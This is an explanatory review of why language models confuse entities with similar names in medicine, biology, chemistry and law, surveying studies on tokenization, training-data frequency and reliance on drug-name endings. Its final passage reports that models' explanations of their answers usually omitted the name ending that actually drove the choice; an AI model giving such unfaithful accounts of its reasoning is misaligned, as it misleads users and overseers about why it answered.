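# Why language models confuse entities with similar names in specialist fields

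## What the error is and why specialist names are so alike

Hydralazine is a drug for high blood pressure, and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine for itching, hives and anxiety. Their names differ by three letters, and pharmacists have been mixing them up for years. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make a similar mistake. When a user asks about one of two things with similar names, the model may describe the other. The risk exists wherever specialists work with large sets of similar names, as they do in medicine, biology, chemistry and law. The error is hard to catch because the wrong answer may accurately describe something else.

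An *entity* is the particular thing a name refers to, such as one drug, species, compound or court case. A *confusable pair* is two different entities in one field whose names are close in spelling, sound or structure. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization that collects reports of medication errors, gives reasons people confuse hydralazine and hydroxyzine in its notice *One drug pair name that often results in confusion*. The names share their first four letters. Pharmacies often store the drugs side by side, computer screens list them together, and both come in strengths of 10, 25, 50 and 100 mg. Only the shared letters, and perhaps the shared strengths, apply to a language model, because they make the text about one drug look like the text about the other.

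### Merging, splitting and invented names

*Merging* means treating two entities as one, or giving one the properties of the other. In one case from *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, whether antazoline, an antihistamine, works for allergic conjunctivitis. The model answered that antazoline narrows blood vessels and is not a standard treatment for the allergy. The drug that narrows blood vessels is naphazoline. This is a *swap error*, an answer that is false of the entity in the question but true of the other member of its confusable pair. Calling hydroxyzine an antibiotic would also be wrong, but it would not be a swap error, and it would be much weaker evidence of a mix-up with hydralazine.

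We can rarely tell from a single case why a model confused two names. For example, antazoline and naphazoline have similar spellings, but manufacturers have also sold the two drugs together in eye drops, so their names appear together in text. A model that confuses them could have learned the association from that text rather than from the spelling.

*Splitting* is the opposite error, in which a model treats two names for one entity as names for different things. Hydroxyzine also goes by the brand names Vistaril and Atarax, and a model that listed different side effects for Atarax and hydroxyzine would be splitting. Gallifant et al. (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in two sets of medical exam questions, and the scores of the open and commercial models they tested fell by 1 to 10%. The researchers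 suspect that models had already seen the questions in their original wording, which may explain some of the drop. *ColdDDI* (2026) reports a more direct test on 556 pairs of drugs that might interact. When the researchers replaced the drugs' names with synonyms, a small model they had trained to predict interactions from the names alone changed its answer on about 27% of the pairs. A version that also received background facts about each drug changed its answers much less often.

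A model can also accept an invented name as real. Mo and colleagues joined the made-up syllables "dimi-" to the "-cillin" of ampicillin, and models described the resulting "dimicillin" as a treatment for bacterial infections. This behavior is closely related to merging, except that one of the two names belongs to no real drug. The researchers checked 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real and traced claims in 55 of them to actual drugs.

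### From a name to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are often shorter than a word. The model handles these tokens as units, so it does not receive a name as a string of letters. The tokenizer might cut hydralazine into "hyd", "ral" and "azine", and hydroxyzine into "hyd", "roxy" and "zine". The cuts vary from model to model and are based on the statistics of text rather than on the drugs' chemistry.

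Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer adjusts every vector using information from the tokens before it. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the early to middle layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word at its last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the start of this process to the first few layers, but it studied common English words, not drug names. Later layers add what the model has learned about the word. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, until the answer is complete.

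If the early layers build nearly the same vector for hydralazine as for hydroxyzine, the later layers have little information to distinguish the drugs, and the model may confuse them.

The model stores what it has learned in its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that govern these calculations. Developers set them by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in an enormous body of *training text* and adjusting the parameters to make each prediction a little better. The model learns about hydroxyzine only from the passages that mention it, whereas a pharmacy database would give the drug its own numbered record. Most specialist names belong to the *long tail*, the many entities that each appear rarely in the training text.

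*Encoding* a fact means storing it in the model's parameters, and *recall* means producing it in response to a question. A model can fail at either. Similar facts about other entities can interfere with learning or recalling a fact, which researchers call *interference*. In *overshadowing*, a more common fact displaces a rarer one in the output. Developers can also try to avoid relying on the model's memory. *Retrieval* fetches outside documents and supplies them with the question, while *entity linking* matches a name in a text to one record in a reference list that gives each entity a unique identifier.

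### Four ways of making similar names

Specialists often give different things similar names, and for good reason, so confusable pairs are more than a minor nuisance.

A drug usually has three names, as Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* (2024) explains. For example, the same substance has the chemical name 2-(4-isobutylphenyl)propionic acid, the generic name ibuprofen and the brand name Advil. The World Health Organization (WHO) approves generic names for worldwide use and wants them to carry information. The "-profen" in ibuprofen marks it as one of a family of anti-inflammatory painkillers, and "ibu-" distinguishes it from its relative ketoprofen. Drug-naming bodies call the shared part the "stem", but Mo and colleagues use "stem" for the rest of the word, so here "-profen" is a *class affix* and "ibu-" is the *distinctive part*.

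The WHO also wants generic names to be hard to confuse, and the two aims conflict. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) examined all 7,987 generic names the WHO recommended between 1952 and August 2012. The conflict is clearest among the monoclonal antibodies, a large group of engineered proteins. The rules prescribe the last seven letters of siplizumab, ruplizumab and teplizumab, and only the first two of the remaining three letters differ.

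The ending of a drug's name also doesn't reliably show its class. "-Micin" and "-mycin" sound identical but mark antibiotics from different groups of bacteria. The letters "vir" indicate an antiviral in some names, but not in virginiamycin. More than a fifth of the single-word names end in "-ine", including hydralazine and hydroxyzine, which have different uses.

Biologists give each species a two-part Latin name, with a genus shared by a group of related species followed by an epithet that picks out one of them. The genus works much like a class affix. English oak is *Quercus robur* and northern red oak is *Quercus rubra*, so even their epithets are nearly the same. Epithets also recur across unrelated groups, because many are ordinary descriptions. Garden thyme and common lilac are both *vulgaris*, which means "common".

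A systematic chemical name lists the parts of a molecule and numbers the positions where they attach, so similar molecules are bound to have similar names. For example, propan-2-ol, the alcohol in most rubbing alcohol, and propan-1-ol, a different solvent, have names that differ by a single digit.

Court cases are the exception, since their names resemble each other mostly by accident. A case takes its name from its parties, and no office screens the names for similarity. *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) and *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) are both US Supreme Court decisions about men the government held as enemy combatants. *Hamdi* dealt with a citizen's right to challenge his detention, and *Hamdan* with trials before military commissions. Such similarities are common because the same officials and agencies appear in so many lawsuits.

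### Measuring how alike two names are

The simplest measure of similarity between two names is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Hydralazine becomes hydroxyzine with three substitutions (*a* to *o*, *l* to *x* and *a* to *y*), so their edit distance is 3.

A program finds the smallest number of edits by working through the names a letter at a time. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other. D(i, j) is the smallest of three values: D(i−1, j) + 1 for a deletion, D(i, j−1) + 1 for an insertion, and D(i−1, j−1) + c for a match or a substitution, where c is 0 if the two letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The program fills in a grid of these values and reads the answer from the last cell.

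Three edits matter less in a long name than in a short one. Kondrak and Dorr (2006), in *Automatic identification of confusable drug names*, work through the brand names Zantac (for heartburn) and Xanax (for anxiety), which are also three edits apart. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer name shows the difference. So does dividing twice the number of two-letter sequences the names share by the total number of such sequences in both names.

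| Measure | Hydralazine / hydroxyzine | Zantac / Xanax |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 3 | 3 |
| Edit distance ÷ length of longer name | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Overlap in two-letter sequences (1 = complete) | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Bryan and colleagues used edit distance to measure how similar generic drug names are. They compared a random sample of 71 names with all 7,111 single-word names, making 504,881 comparisons. About 0.3% of the pairs (1,463) were four or fewer edits apart, but 15 of the 71 names had at least one neighbor within two edits. Class affixes account for much of the similarity between the closest names. Of the 21 pairs one or two edits apart, 18 shared an affix, compared with 63% of pairs three edits apart and 26% of pairs four edits apart. The researchers extrapolate that some 1,500 names on the full list have a neighbor within two edits, but the sample is small and they call this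 estimate conjectural.

Edit distance compares only spelling. Zantac and Xanax are more alike when spoken than when written, so Kondrak and Dorr developed a measure that compares pronunciations. Their work contributed to the *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to check a drug name against several databases of existing names. POCA scores each pair from 0 to 100 for spelling and for sound, then averages the two into a combined score. The FDA treats 70 or more as high similarity and 55 up to 70 as moderate.

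Such scores can be checked against lists of names that people really mix up. The List of Confused Drug Names from ISMP (2024) contains pairs that the institute has published in its safety alerts, along with pairs for which it or the FDA recommends special lettering. An earlier edition had about 528 pairs, according to The Hospitalist, though that figure may count each pair twice because the list enters every pair in both directions. The list pairs hydralazine with hydroxyzine, printing them as hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine to highlight the letters that differ. It also pairs hydroxyzine with hydrochlorothiazide, hydromorphone, hydroxyurea and a brand called Hydrogesic.

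Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names for which the FDA or ISMP recommends the special lettering. The average score was 69.5, just below the threshold for high similarity, and 94% of the pairs scored at least 55. The most similar pair, hydroxyprogesterone and medroxyprogesterone, scored 90. Only 31% of the pairs shared a class affix, so the naming rules explain some, but not most, of the resemblance on these lists.

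Those averages make the link between similarity and confusion look stronger than it is. Over a third of the pairs scored 65 or less, a level so common among generic names that the American naming body does not reject a new name for it. Metformin and metronidazole scored 46, yet people confuse them. For 72% of the names, some other marketed drug's name had a higher POCA similarity score than the listed partner's. Similar spelling raises the risk of confusion, but whether people confuse two names often depends on something else. POCA scores letters and sounds, while a language model processes tokens, so names that look similar to a pharmacist may not have similar tokens.

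### Four candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations of why a model confuses such names. Its training data may have contained too little about the rarer entity for the model to learn what sets that entity apart. The model may infer an entity's properties from part of the name's spelling. It may have learned about both entities, but the similar information it stored about them may interfere. Or it may lack the answer and give one anyway, when it should have abstained.

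## First explanation: the model has read too little about the rarer entity

Doctors all over the world prescribe amoxicillin, but only hospitals in a few European countries use temocillin, another penicillin, which is given by injection. Amoxicillin therefore appears in far more of a model's training text. According to the first explanation, that imbalance is enough to cause a mix-up. The model has learned what penicillins have in common but not what sets temocillin apart, so it fills in missing details about temocillin with facts about amoxicillin.

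The case for this explanation starts with the well-established finding that models do badly on questions about rare things. The two studies that did most to establish it date from late 2022 and tested general knowledge, such as poets' birthplaces, on models that are now several generations old.

### Counting what a model has read

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, worked mostly with models whose training text is public, so they could count the documents relevant to each question. They ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text for about three weeks to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they read one such document for each of 300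 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. The questions with few relevant documents don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since on a second set of questions, people who had the source text in front of them scored highest on the rarest ones.

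Accuracy depended on how often the two entities appeared together. When a pair shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the question's entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. A drug could therefore appear in thousands of price lists and still be effectively rare if hardly any text explains how it works.

To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. This removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with. This is good evidence that training a model on more documents about a fact makes it better at recalling that fact. It is weaker evidence about mix-ups because the researchers marked answers only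 as right or wrong, so giving a fact about a similarly named entity counted the same as any other mistake.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of an entity's Wikipedia article. They tested ten models on about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions covered 16 kinds of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3 answered about 35% correctly. In its davinci-003 version, accuracy rose with page views (a correlation of roughly 0.4). On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, that version answered 19% correctly, and two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, answered 15% and 16% correctly.

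The two groups disagreed about how much larger models would help. Mallen and colleagues found that extra size mainly improved recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady but very slow gains on rare facts too. On their trend line, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters, several million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This figure is not a reliable forecast, because it extrapolates far beyond the models tested and developers have since changed much besides model size.

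### Newer models and rarer words

*NanoKnow* (2026) also links frequency to accuracy. A small open model was more than twice as accurate when the answer to a question appeared in over 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 entities and measured what share of the recorded facts about them a model could produce, and what share of the facts it produced were right. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the recorded facts about the least popular entities and 39% of those about the most popular, but its accuracy was similar for both, at 76% and 79%. Rarity mostly led this model to give fewer facts, not more false ones, which does not fit well with the idea that models fill gaps in their knowledge. The results for DeepSeek V3.2 fit the idea better, since its accuracy rose from 51% for the least popular entities to 63% for the most popular. A model also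 has less opportunity to leave facts out when a user asks about one particular detail.

An entity can be common under one name and rare under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, counted both an entity's total mentions and its mentions under the name used in the question. In the ten models whose training text they could search, accuracy rose with both counts. When a question used an entity's usual name, however, accuracy depended on the total rather than on the count for that name. Text about Atarax, a brand of hydroxyzine, may therefore help a model answer questions about hydroxyzine. The link was weak, with a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.15 between total mentions and accuracy after allowing for the frequency of the name. Part of the weakness comes from the overlap between the two counts, but much besides frequency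 clearly affects whether a model answers correctly.

In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a mix-up. They took pairs of equally rare words, had a large model write a sentence for each, and swapped the words between the sentences. In a simplified example, a model should find "The cat is sleeping on the mat" more probable than "The boat is sleeping on the mat". The 16 models they tested were tiny by current standards and had trained on only 10 or 100 million words.

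Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points between the most common words and those that occurred once in the training text. Accuracy on the words that occurred once was still above the 50% expected from guessing, either because the models had learned something from a single occurrence or because they could infer a word's meaning from its pieces. The researchers then placed a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence. This raised accuracy by about 5 points on average for words with fewer than eight occurrences, as expected if the models had read too little. However, the words in a pair need not look alike (one pair is "captivation" and "spectrography"), so the test measures whether a model has learned what a rare word means, not whether it can tell similar names apart.

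### How a gap could turn into a neighbor's property

A model that has read little about an entity may describe a neighbor instead because it falls back on what is typical of the group they share. Suppose a user asks how patients take temocillin. From "-cillin" and the little it has read about the drug, the model infers that temocillin is a penicillin, but it has not learned how patients take it. It therefore gives the answer that best fits penicillins in general. Most of what it has read about penicillins concerns amoxicillin and its close relatives, which patients usually swallow, so it answers "by mouth". This is a swap error, even though the model may never have treated temocillin and amoxicillin as the same drug.

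The invented "dimicillin" is the limiting case, since no training text describes it and models had only the class to go on.

This explanation works only if a model learns the general character of a group before the details of each member. *MedLLM* (2026) reports something like this for a very small model, with 0.1 billion parameters. After extra training on medical text, the model had picked up how medical writing sounds without the facts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about half, but its score on four-option medical exam questions rose only from 26.5% to 26.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

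Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found an order of learning inside single records. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper at all. The number of citations each paper had received stood in for how often its details appear in the training text. Among the 68 partly wrong references, the more-cited papers had more of seven details correct, with a rank correlation of 0.667. The details differed a good deal in how closely they followed citations:

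| Detail | Correlation between being correct and citations (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, starting from fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year had no detectable link with citations. Niimi interprets this to mean that the model usually fills in a year when the topic was being actively researched, substituting a value typical of the group for the missing detail.

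Niimi also estimated two thresholds. A fitted curve suggests that the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them at about 90 citations. The second threshold, from which the model can reproduce references almost word for word, is 1,248 citations. That is the citation count of the least cited paper with a near-perfect reference, and the model got the references for several more highly cited papers wrong. Both numbers are rough guides at best, because they come from one model and 100 references.

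There is also evidence that models fall back on what is common when they have little else to go on. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often gave the most usual answer for a type of question, such as "red" when the question was about a color. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, worked out how this happens for single tokens. A model's probability for the next token w is approximately proportional to a product of two terms:

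P(w | context) ∝ U(w)^λ × L(w)

U(w) is the token's frequency in the training text, L(w) is the support it gets from the context, and λ sets how much the model relies on frequency. Suppose the context supports two tokens equally, but one is 100 times as common as the other. If λ is 1, the model makes the common token 100 times as likely. If λ is 0.5, the ratio is 10, and if λ is 0, the tokens are equally likely. In Llama-3.2-3B, λ rose as sentence openings became vaguer, from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". It was generally lower in larger models, and lower in reasoning models than in their base models, so the pull toward common tokens may be weaker in the strongest current systems. The formula shows how a model can rely on frequency when it is unsure, but the most common tokens are commas and articles, so it does not yet show that a model would favor a common drug name like amoxicillin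 over a rarer one.

Frequency also doesn't determine which member of a group a model will treat as typical. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories and found strong shared favorites, with "quartz" making up 98% of the answers in its category and "oak" 95%. But the favorite had the highest word frequency among the models' answers in only 14 categories. "Best-known" in this explanation therefore has to mean more than "most often mentioned", and nobody has established what else it means.

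A familiar wrong answer can also draw a model away from the right one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) replaced randomly chosen wrong options in multiple-choice questions with ones that had more Wikipedia page views than the correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several small open models barely changed, and Gemma-2-9B improved from 29.3% to 33.6%, perhaps because a famous but irrelevant name is easy to rule out. Amoxicillin would presumably be harder to rule out in a question about temocillin.

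### Famous entities get confused too

Rarity is probably not the only cause, because the citation study includes an error involving well-known papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Goodfellow's name first, the journal of the 2020 paper and the year 2023. The subtitle belongs to a much-cited 2013 survey of a different subject by Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors. The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, far above either threshold, so a shortage of text is unlikely to have caused this error, though it is a single case. Niimi attributes the error to interference between similar records, which is the third explanation.

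A defender of the rarity explanation can reply that confusion depends on how rare an entity is compared with its similarly named neighbor. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this version in *To Know or Not To Know?*. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on 49 names that can refer either to a company or to something else, such as Amazon, Jaguar and Boeing. They scored whether an answer was about the right entity, not whether it was true. The models answered about the right entity 85.4% of the time when a question called for the meaning they preferred, and 74.5% of the time when it called for the other meaning. Stating the type of entity in the question raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%.

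The models tended to prefer the meaning with the more popular Wikipedia page. None of them interpreted "Provide the date of birth for Boeing" as a question about William Boeing, and Mixtral replied that Boeing was a company even when the question said "person". Yet all six could describe both meanings of every name when asked directly. They had therefore read enough about the rarer meaning to learn it, but failed to retrieve what they had stored. The two meanings also shared exactly the same name, so spelling could not help a model tell them apart.

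Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the explanation to a harder test in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They gave 12,293 factual questions to each of two small open models and measured how much each wrong answer depended on the name in the question. They blocked the flow of information from the name's tokens to the rest of the calculation and recorded how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They classed an error as driven by what the model associates with that name if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers.

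In Llama-3-8B, 94% of the answers about the least popular entities were errors that depended little on the name, and 1% were errors driven by it. For the most popular entities, the figures were 34% and 14%. In a typical error of the first kind, the model gives a plausible American city as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston. In a typical error of the second kind, it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city often mentioned with him.

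This is evidence against the simple form of the explanation. When models had read little about an entity, they mostly made generic guesses, while errors based on real associations were far more common for famous entities. The cutoff is strict, since many correct answers must fall below their own average, so some errors partly due to the name will have been counted as generic guesses. Drug names may also behave differently from people's names, because "temocillin" identifies a class and "Brenda Johnston" does not.

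More text can even strengthen a false association, as it may have done for antazoline and naphazoline. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports that sentences were more likely to be true when their entities appeared together more often in a body of text, but that counting such appearances also rewarded some false claims about familiar entities. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that when researchers changed one fact in a model, nearby facts about popular entities flipped more often than those about rare ones. Similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, accounted for only a small part of these flips.

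### Evidence from medicine

Fewer studies cover specialist fields, and most of those concern tasks other than answering questions. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained models to match biomedical terms to their identifiers in reference lists. It reports that success depended partly on how often the terms and identifiers appear in biomedical text, such as the papers in the PubMed Central archive.

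*En-ViMedNER* (2026) found a looser relationship between frequency and accuracy in a task where models label the medical terms in a text by type. Two rare labels, for viruses and for body substances, scored 59 and 61 on a 100-point accuracy measure, above the average of 49 across labels. The common label for clinical findings scored lowest of the ten reported. The paper explains that some labels overlap in meaning and are easy to confuse however many examples a model has seen. The study tested labels rather than individual drugs, but its results suggest that frequency and confusability can be separate problems in medicine as well.

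None of these studies compared the number of swap errors with the amount of training text about each member of a confusable pair, as a direct test would. Such a test could also check which entity a model substitutes. If the explanation is right, a model should give a rare drug the properties of the best-known drug in its class, however different the rest of the name looks. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine belong to different classes, so a model that had read too little about hydralazine should confuse it with a better-known blood pressure drug, such as lisinopril, rather than with an antihistamine. Most of the confused pairs in Karet's sample shared no class affix either, so the same may be true of many of them. If a model does describe hydroxyzine when the question is about hydralazine, a shortage of text may have made the error possible, but something else, most obviously the spelling, must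 have determined which drug it described.

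## Second explanation: the spelling of the name misleads the model

The spelling of a name could mislead a model in two ways. The model may infer what a drug does from its class affix, and so treat temocillin like any other "-cillin". Or the tokenizer may split the name in a way that obscures what distinguishes it, for example by splitting temocillin into "tem", "oc" and "illin". Either could happen without the other, since a model could rely on "-cillin" however the tokenizer splits the word, and an awkward split could obscure a name that has no affix. There is good evidence that models use affixes, but far less that awkward splits make them confuse entities.

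### Invented drugs with real endings

Researchers can test what a model infers from a name's ending by attaching that ending to an otherwise meaningless name. Mo and colleagues did this using an American Medical Association list of 655 affixes, which gives an example drug and a class definition for each. They prepared three names per affix: a real drug (ampicillin), an invented drug with the same ending (dimicillin) and a control in which neither half was real (dimiglimto). They searched Google for the invented drugs to check that no medicine had those names.

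Ten models then answered multiple-choice and open questions. For the multiple-choice question "What is dimicillin?", the options were the definition of the penicillin class, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The open questions were about whether the drug was effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each open answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human annotators on 92% of 300 sampled answers.

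Models picked the class definition, or discussed the drug as real, more often for names like dimicillin than for the control names. In the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-70B and two versions of Gemini Flash did this more than the models with 7 billion parameters, so larger models are not always less prone to the error. In the open questions, two small models with extra medical training made the error most often. One of them, Meditron3-7B, accepted nearly every name, including the controls, which is a different fault from being misled by affixes. Asking models to reason first made them reject more invented drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

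Models tended to treat "tablecillin" as a medicine because of its ending, even though it begins with a familiar word. Some endings influenced the models more reliably than others. When the researchers put ten different beginnings on each affix, many of the most reliable endings were those of targeted cancer drugs, such as PARP and EGFR inhibitors. It is unclear how many endings are that reliable, because the paper's main text reports few, while an appendix describes them as widespread in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in this test.

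A rougher parallel comes from bacteria. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, gave 57 models 200 invented species names and asked them to rate their knowledge of each, with "NA" as an explicit option. Some names joined a real genus to a made-up epithet (*Mycobacterium ferrum*) or a made-up genus to a real epithet (*Temporibacter coli*). Llama-3.2-3B reported some knowledge of 92% of the names, and GPT-5 of about 2.5%. These totals are a poor measure of reliance on spelling, because a quarter of the names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field". The test also doesn't show which properties the models would have given *Mycobacterium ferrum*, because they only rated their knowledge.

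### Separating the two halves of a name

When a drug is invented, the model has little information about it besides the ending of its name. It is harder to tell whether a model also relies on the ending for a drug it has read about, because knowing ampicillin and knowing "-cillin" lead to the same answer. Mo and colleagues tested this with 653 real drugs, comparing each name with altered versions that kept only the affix, only the distinctive part, or neither. They repeated the comparison with ten sets of made-up replacements. For every version, they recorded the probability the model gave to the right definition in the multiple-choice test and to "Yes" in the open test, which asked whether the drug works.

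Call these probabilities F for the full name, A for the affix only, D for the distinctive part only, and N for neither. The difference F − N shows how much better the model does with the real name than with gibberish, and three scores divide it up:

Affix score = (A − N) / (F − N)

Stem score = (D − N) / (F − N)

Holistic score = (F − A − D + N) / (F − N)

The stem score measures the contribution of the distinctive part of the name, and the holistic score measures the knowledge that appears only when both parts are present. Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 given the full name, 0.70 given only the affix, 0.20 given only the distinctive part, and 0.10 given neither. F − N is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix score is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75, the stem score is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125, and the holistic score is (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. The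 scores add up to 1, and the ending of the drug's name accounts for three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug.

The researchers averaged each drug's scores over the ten sets and classified the drug by its highest score. If that score led the next highest by less than 0.1, they classed the drug as mixed. If F − N was not reliably above 0.1, they classed it as having no signal, because the model barely distinguished the real name from a made-up one. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which ruled out many closed models. The researchers applied it to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meditron3-7B, which is a medical version of the same Qwen model.

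| Model and test | Affix | Holistic | Distinctive part | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo, open | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron, open | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

In the multiple-choice test, the affix dominated for 45% to 51% of the drugs that gave any signal. In the open test, its share fell to between 22% and 28%, and knowledge of the whole name became more important. So how much a model relies on the ending depends on the question. The ending often identifies a drug's class, but it less often shows whether the drug suits a particular condition.

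The no-signal column has the largest number in every row. In the multiple-choice test, the models chose the right definition for 13% to 24% of the drugs in that column, no better than guessing among four options. So for many real drugs, these small models could use neither the ending nor the rest of the name. Meditron's 474 in the open test comes instead from its tendency to accept any name.

Relying on the affix only slightly reduced the models' accuracy in the multiple-choice test. They chose the right definition for 74% to 85% of the affix-dependent drugs, compared with 76% to 89% of the holistic ones. However, the wrong options described unrelated drugs, so a model could answer correctly by using the name's ending to tell, for example, a penicillin from a painkiller. The test didn't measure whether the models could tell one penicillin from another.

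The scores also connect spelling to the shortage of text. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often it mentions each drug. The counts ranged from zero (37 drugs) to over a million (28 drugs). In the multiple-choice test, the affix score fell as mentions rose (a rank correlation of −0.21) and the holistic score rose (0.17). Both results held after the researchers allowed for how confidently the model recognized the full name. In the open test, the holistic score again rose with mentions (0.19) and the stem score fell (−0.22), but the affix score had no significant link with mentions (−0.06). These correlations are weak, and they leave out the drugs with no signal. Still, they suggest that a shortage of text and a misleading spelling can contribute to the same error, in which the model has read too little about a drug and bases its answer on the ending of the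 name.

### From the right class to the wrong drug

A model can usefully infer from the ending "-cillin" that temocillin is a penicillin. It makes an error when it then adds details that belong to a different penicillin, and the evidence for this step is mainly examples.

In its answer about antazoline, for example, OLMo described the effects of naphazoline. It also advised people with high blood pressure against using the drug, a warning that suits naphazoline because naphazoline narrows blood vessels. Antazoline had an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52. An affix score above 1 means that OLMo accepted made-up drugs with the same ending more readily than antazoline itself. The negative holistic score means that the full name did worse than its two halves would predict.

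Mo and colleagues interpret this as a transfer from naphazoline to antazoline, but the ending "-azoline" alone might have caused the error. Drug-naming bodies use it both for antihistamines like antazoline and for drugs that narrow blood vessels. The best-known drugs with this ending, such as the nasal decongestants oxymetazoline and xylometazoline, narrow blood vessels. A model that relied only on the ending could therefore have given the same wrong answer without confusing antazoline with naphazoline. The eye drops that combine the two drugs are another possible explanation.

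Seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an affix score of 1.43, shows a messier error. Asked whether it works for lung cancer, OLMo described it as a breast cancer drug and credited it with the targets and trials of other "-ciclib" drugs. But it also gave ABT-199 as another name for seliciclib. That is the code name of venetoclax, a leukemia drug with a different ending, so not all of the confusion followed the affix. By contrast, OLMo described minocycline and zolpidem correctly, and both had high holistic scores. (It did, however, credit zolpidem with an extended-release form called "Zolpimistine", which doesn't exist.)

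These four answers were selected from one small model. The researchers more systematically checked 70 answers that accepted an invented drug. Of these, 55 made claims traceable to real drugs; 22 made only such claims, and 33 mixed them with fabrications. Models commonly presented the invented name as an alias or brand name of a real drug and then listed that drug's properties. Such answers fully merge two drugs, but one of the two is invented. Nobody has yet counted how often models merge two real drugs whose names share an ending.

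The models' explanations give readers little warning that an answer depends on the spelling of a name. The researchers took 70 affix-dependent drugs for each of the three models, along with invented counterparts, and asked the models to explain their multiple-choice answers. With the real names, the models chose the right definition 172 times and mentioned the affix in 7 of those answers. This is weak evidence, since a model that has learned about a drug has no need to mention its ending. The invented names provide stronger evidence because the ending was the only clue. With these names, the models chose the class definition 109 times but mentioned the affix in only 22 of those answers, 12 of which came from OLMo. The other explanations must have left out what led to the choice.

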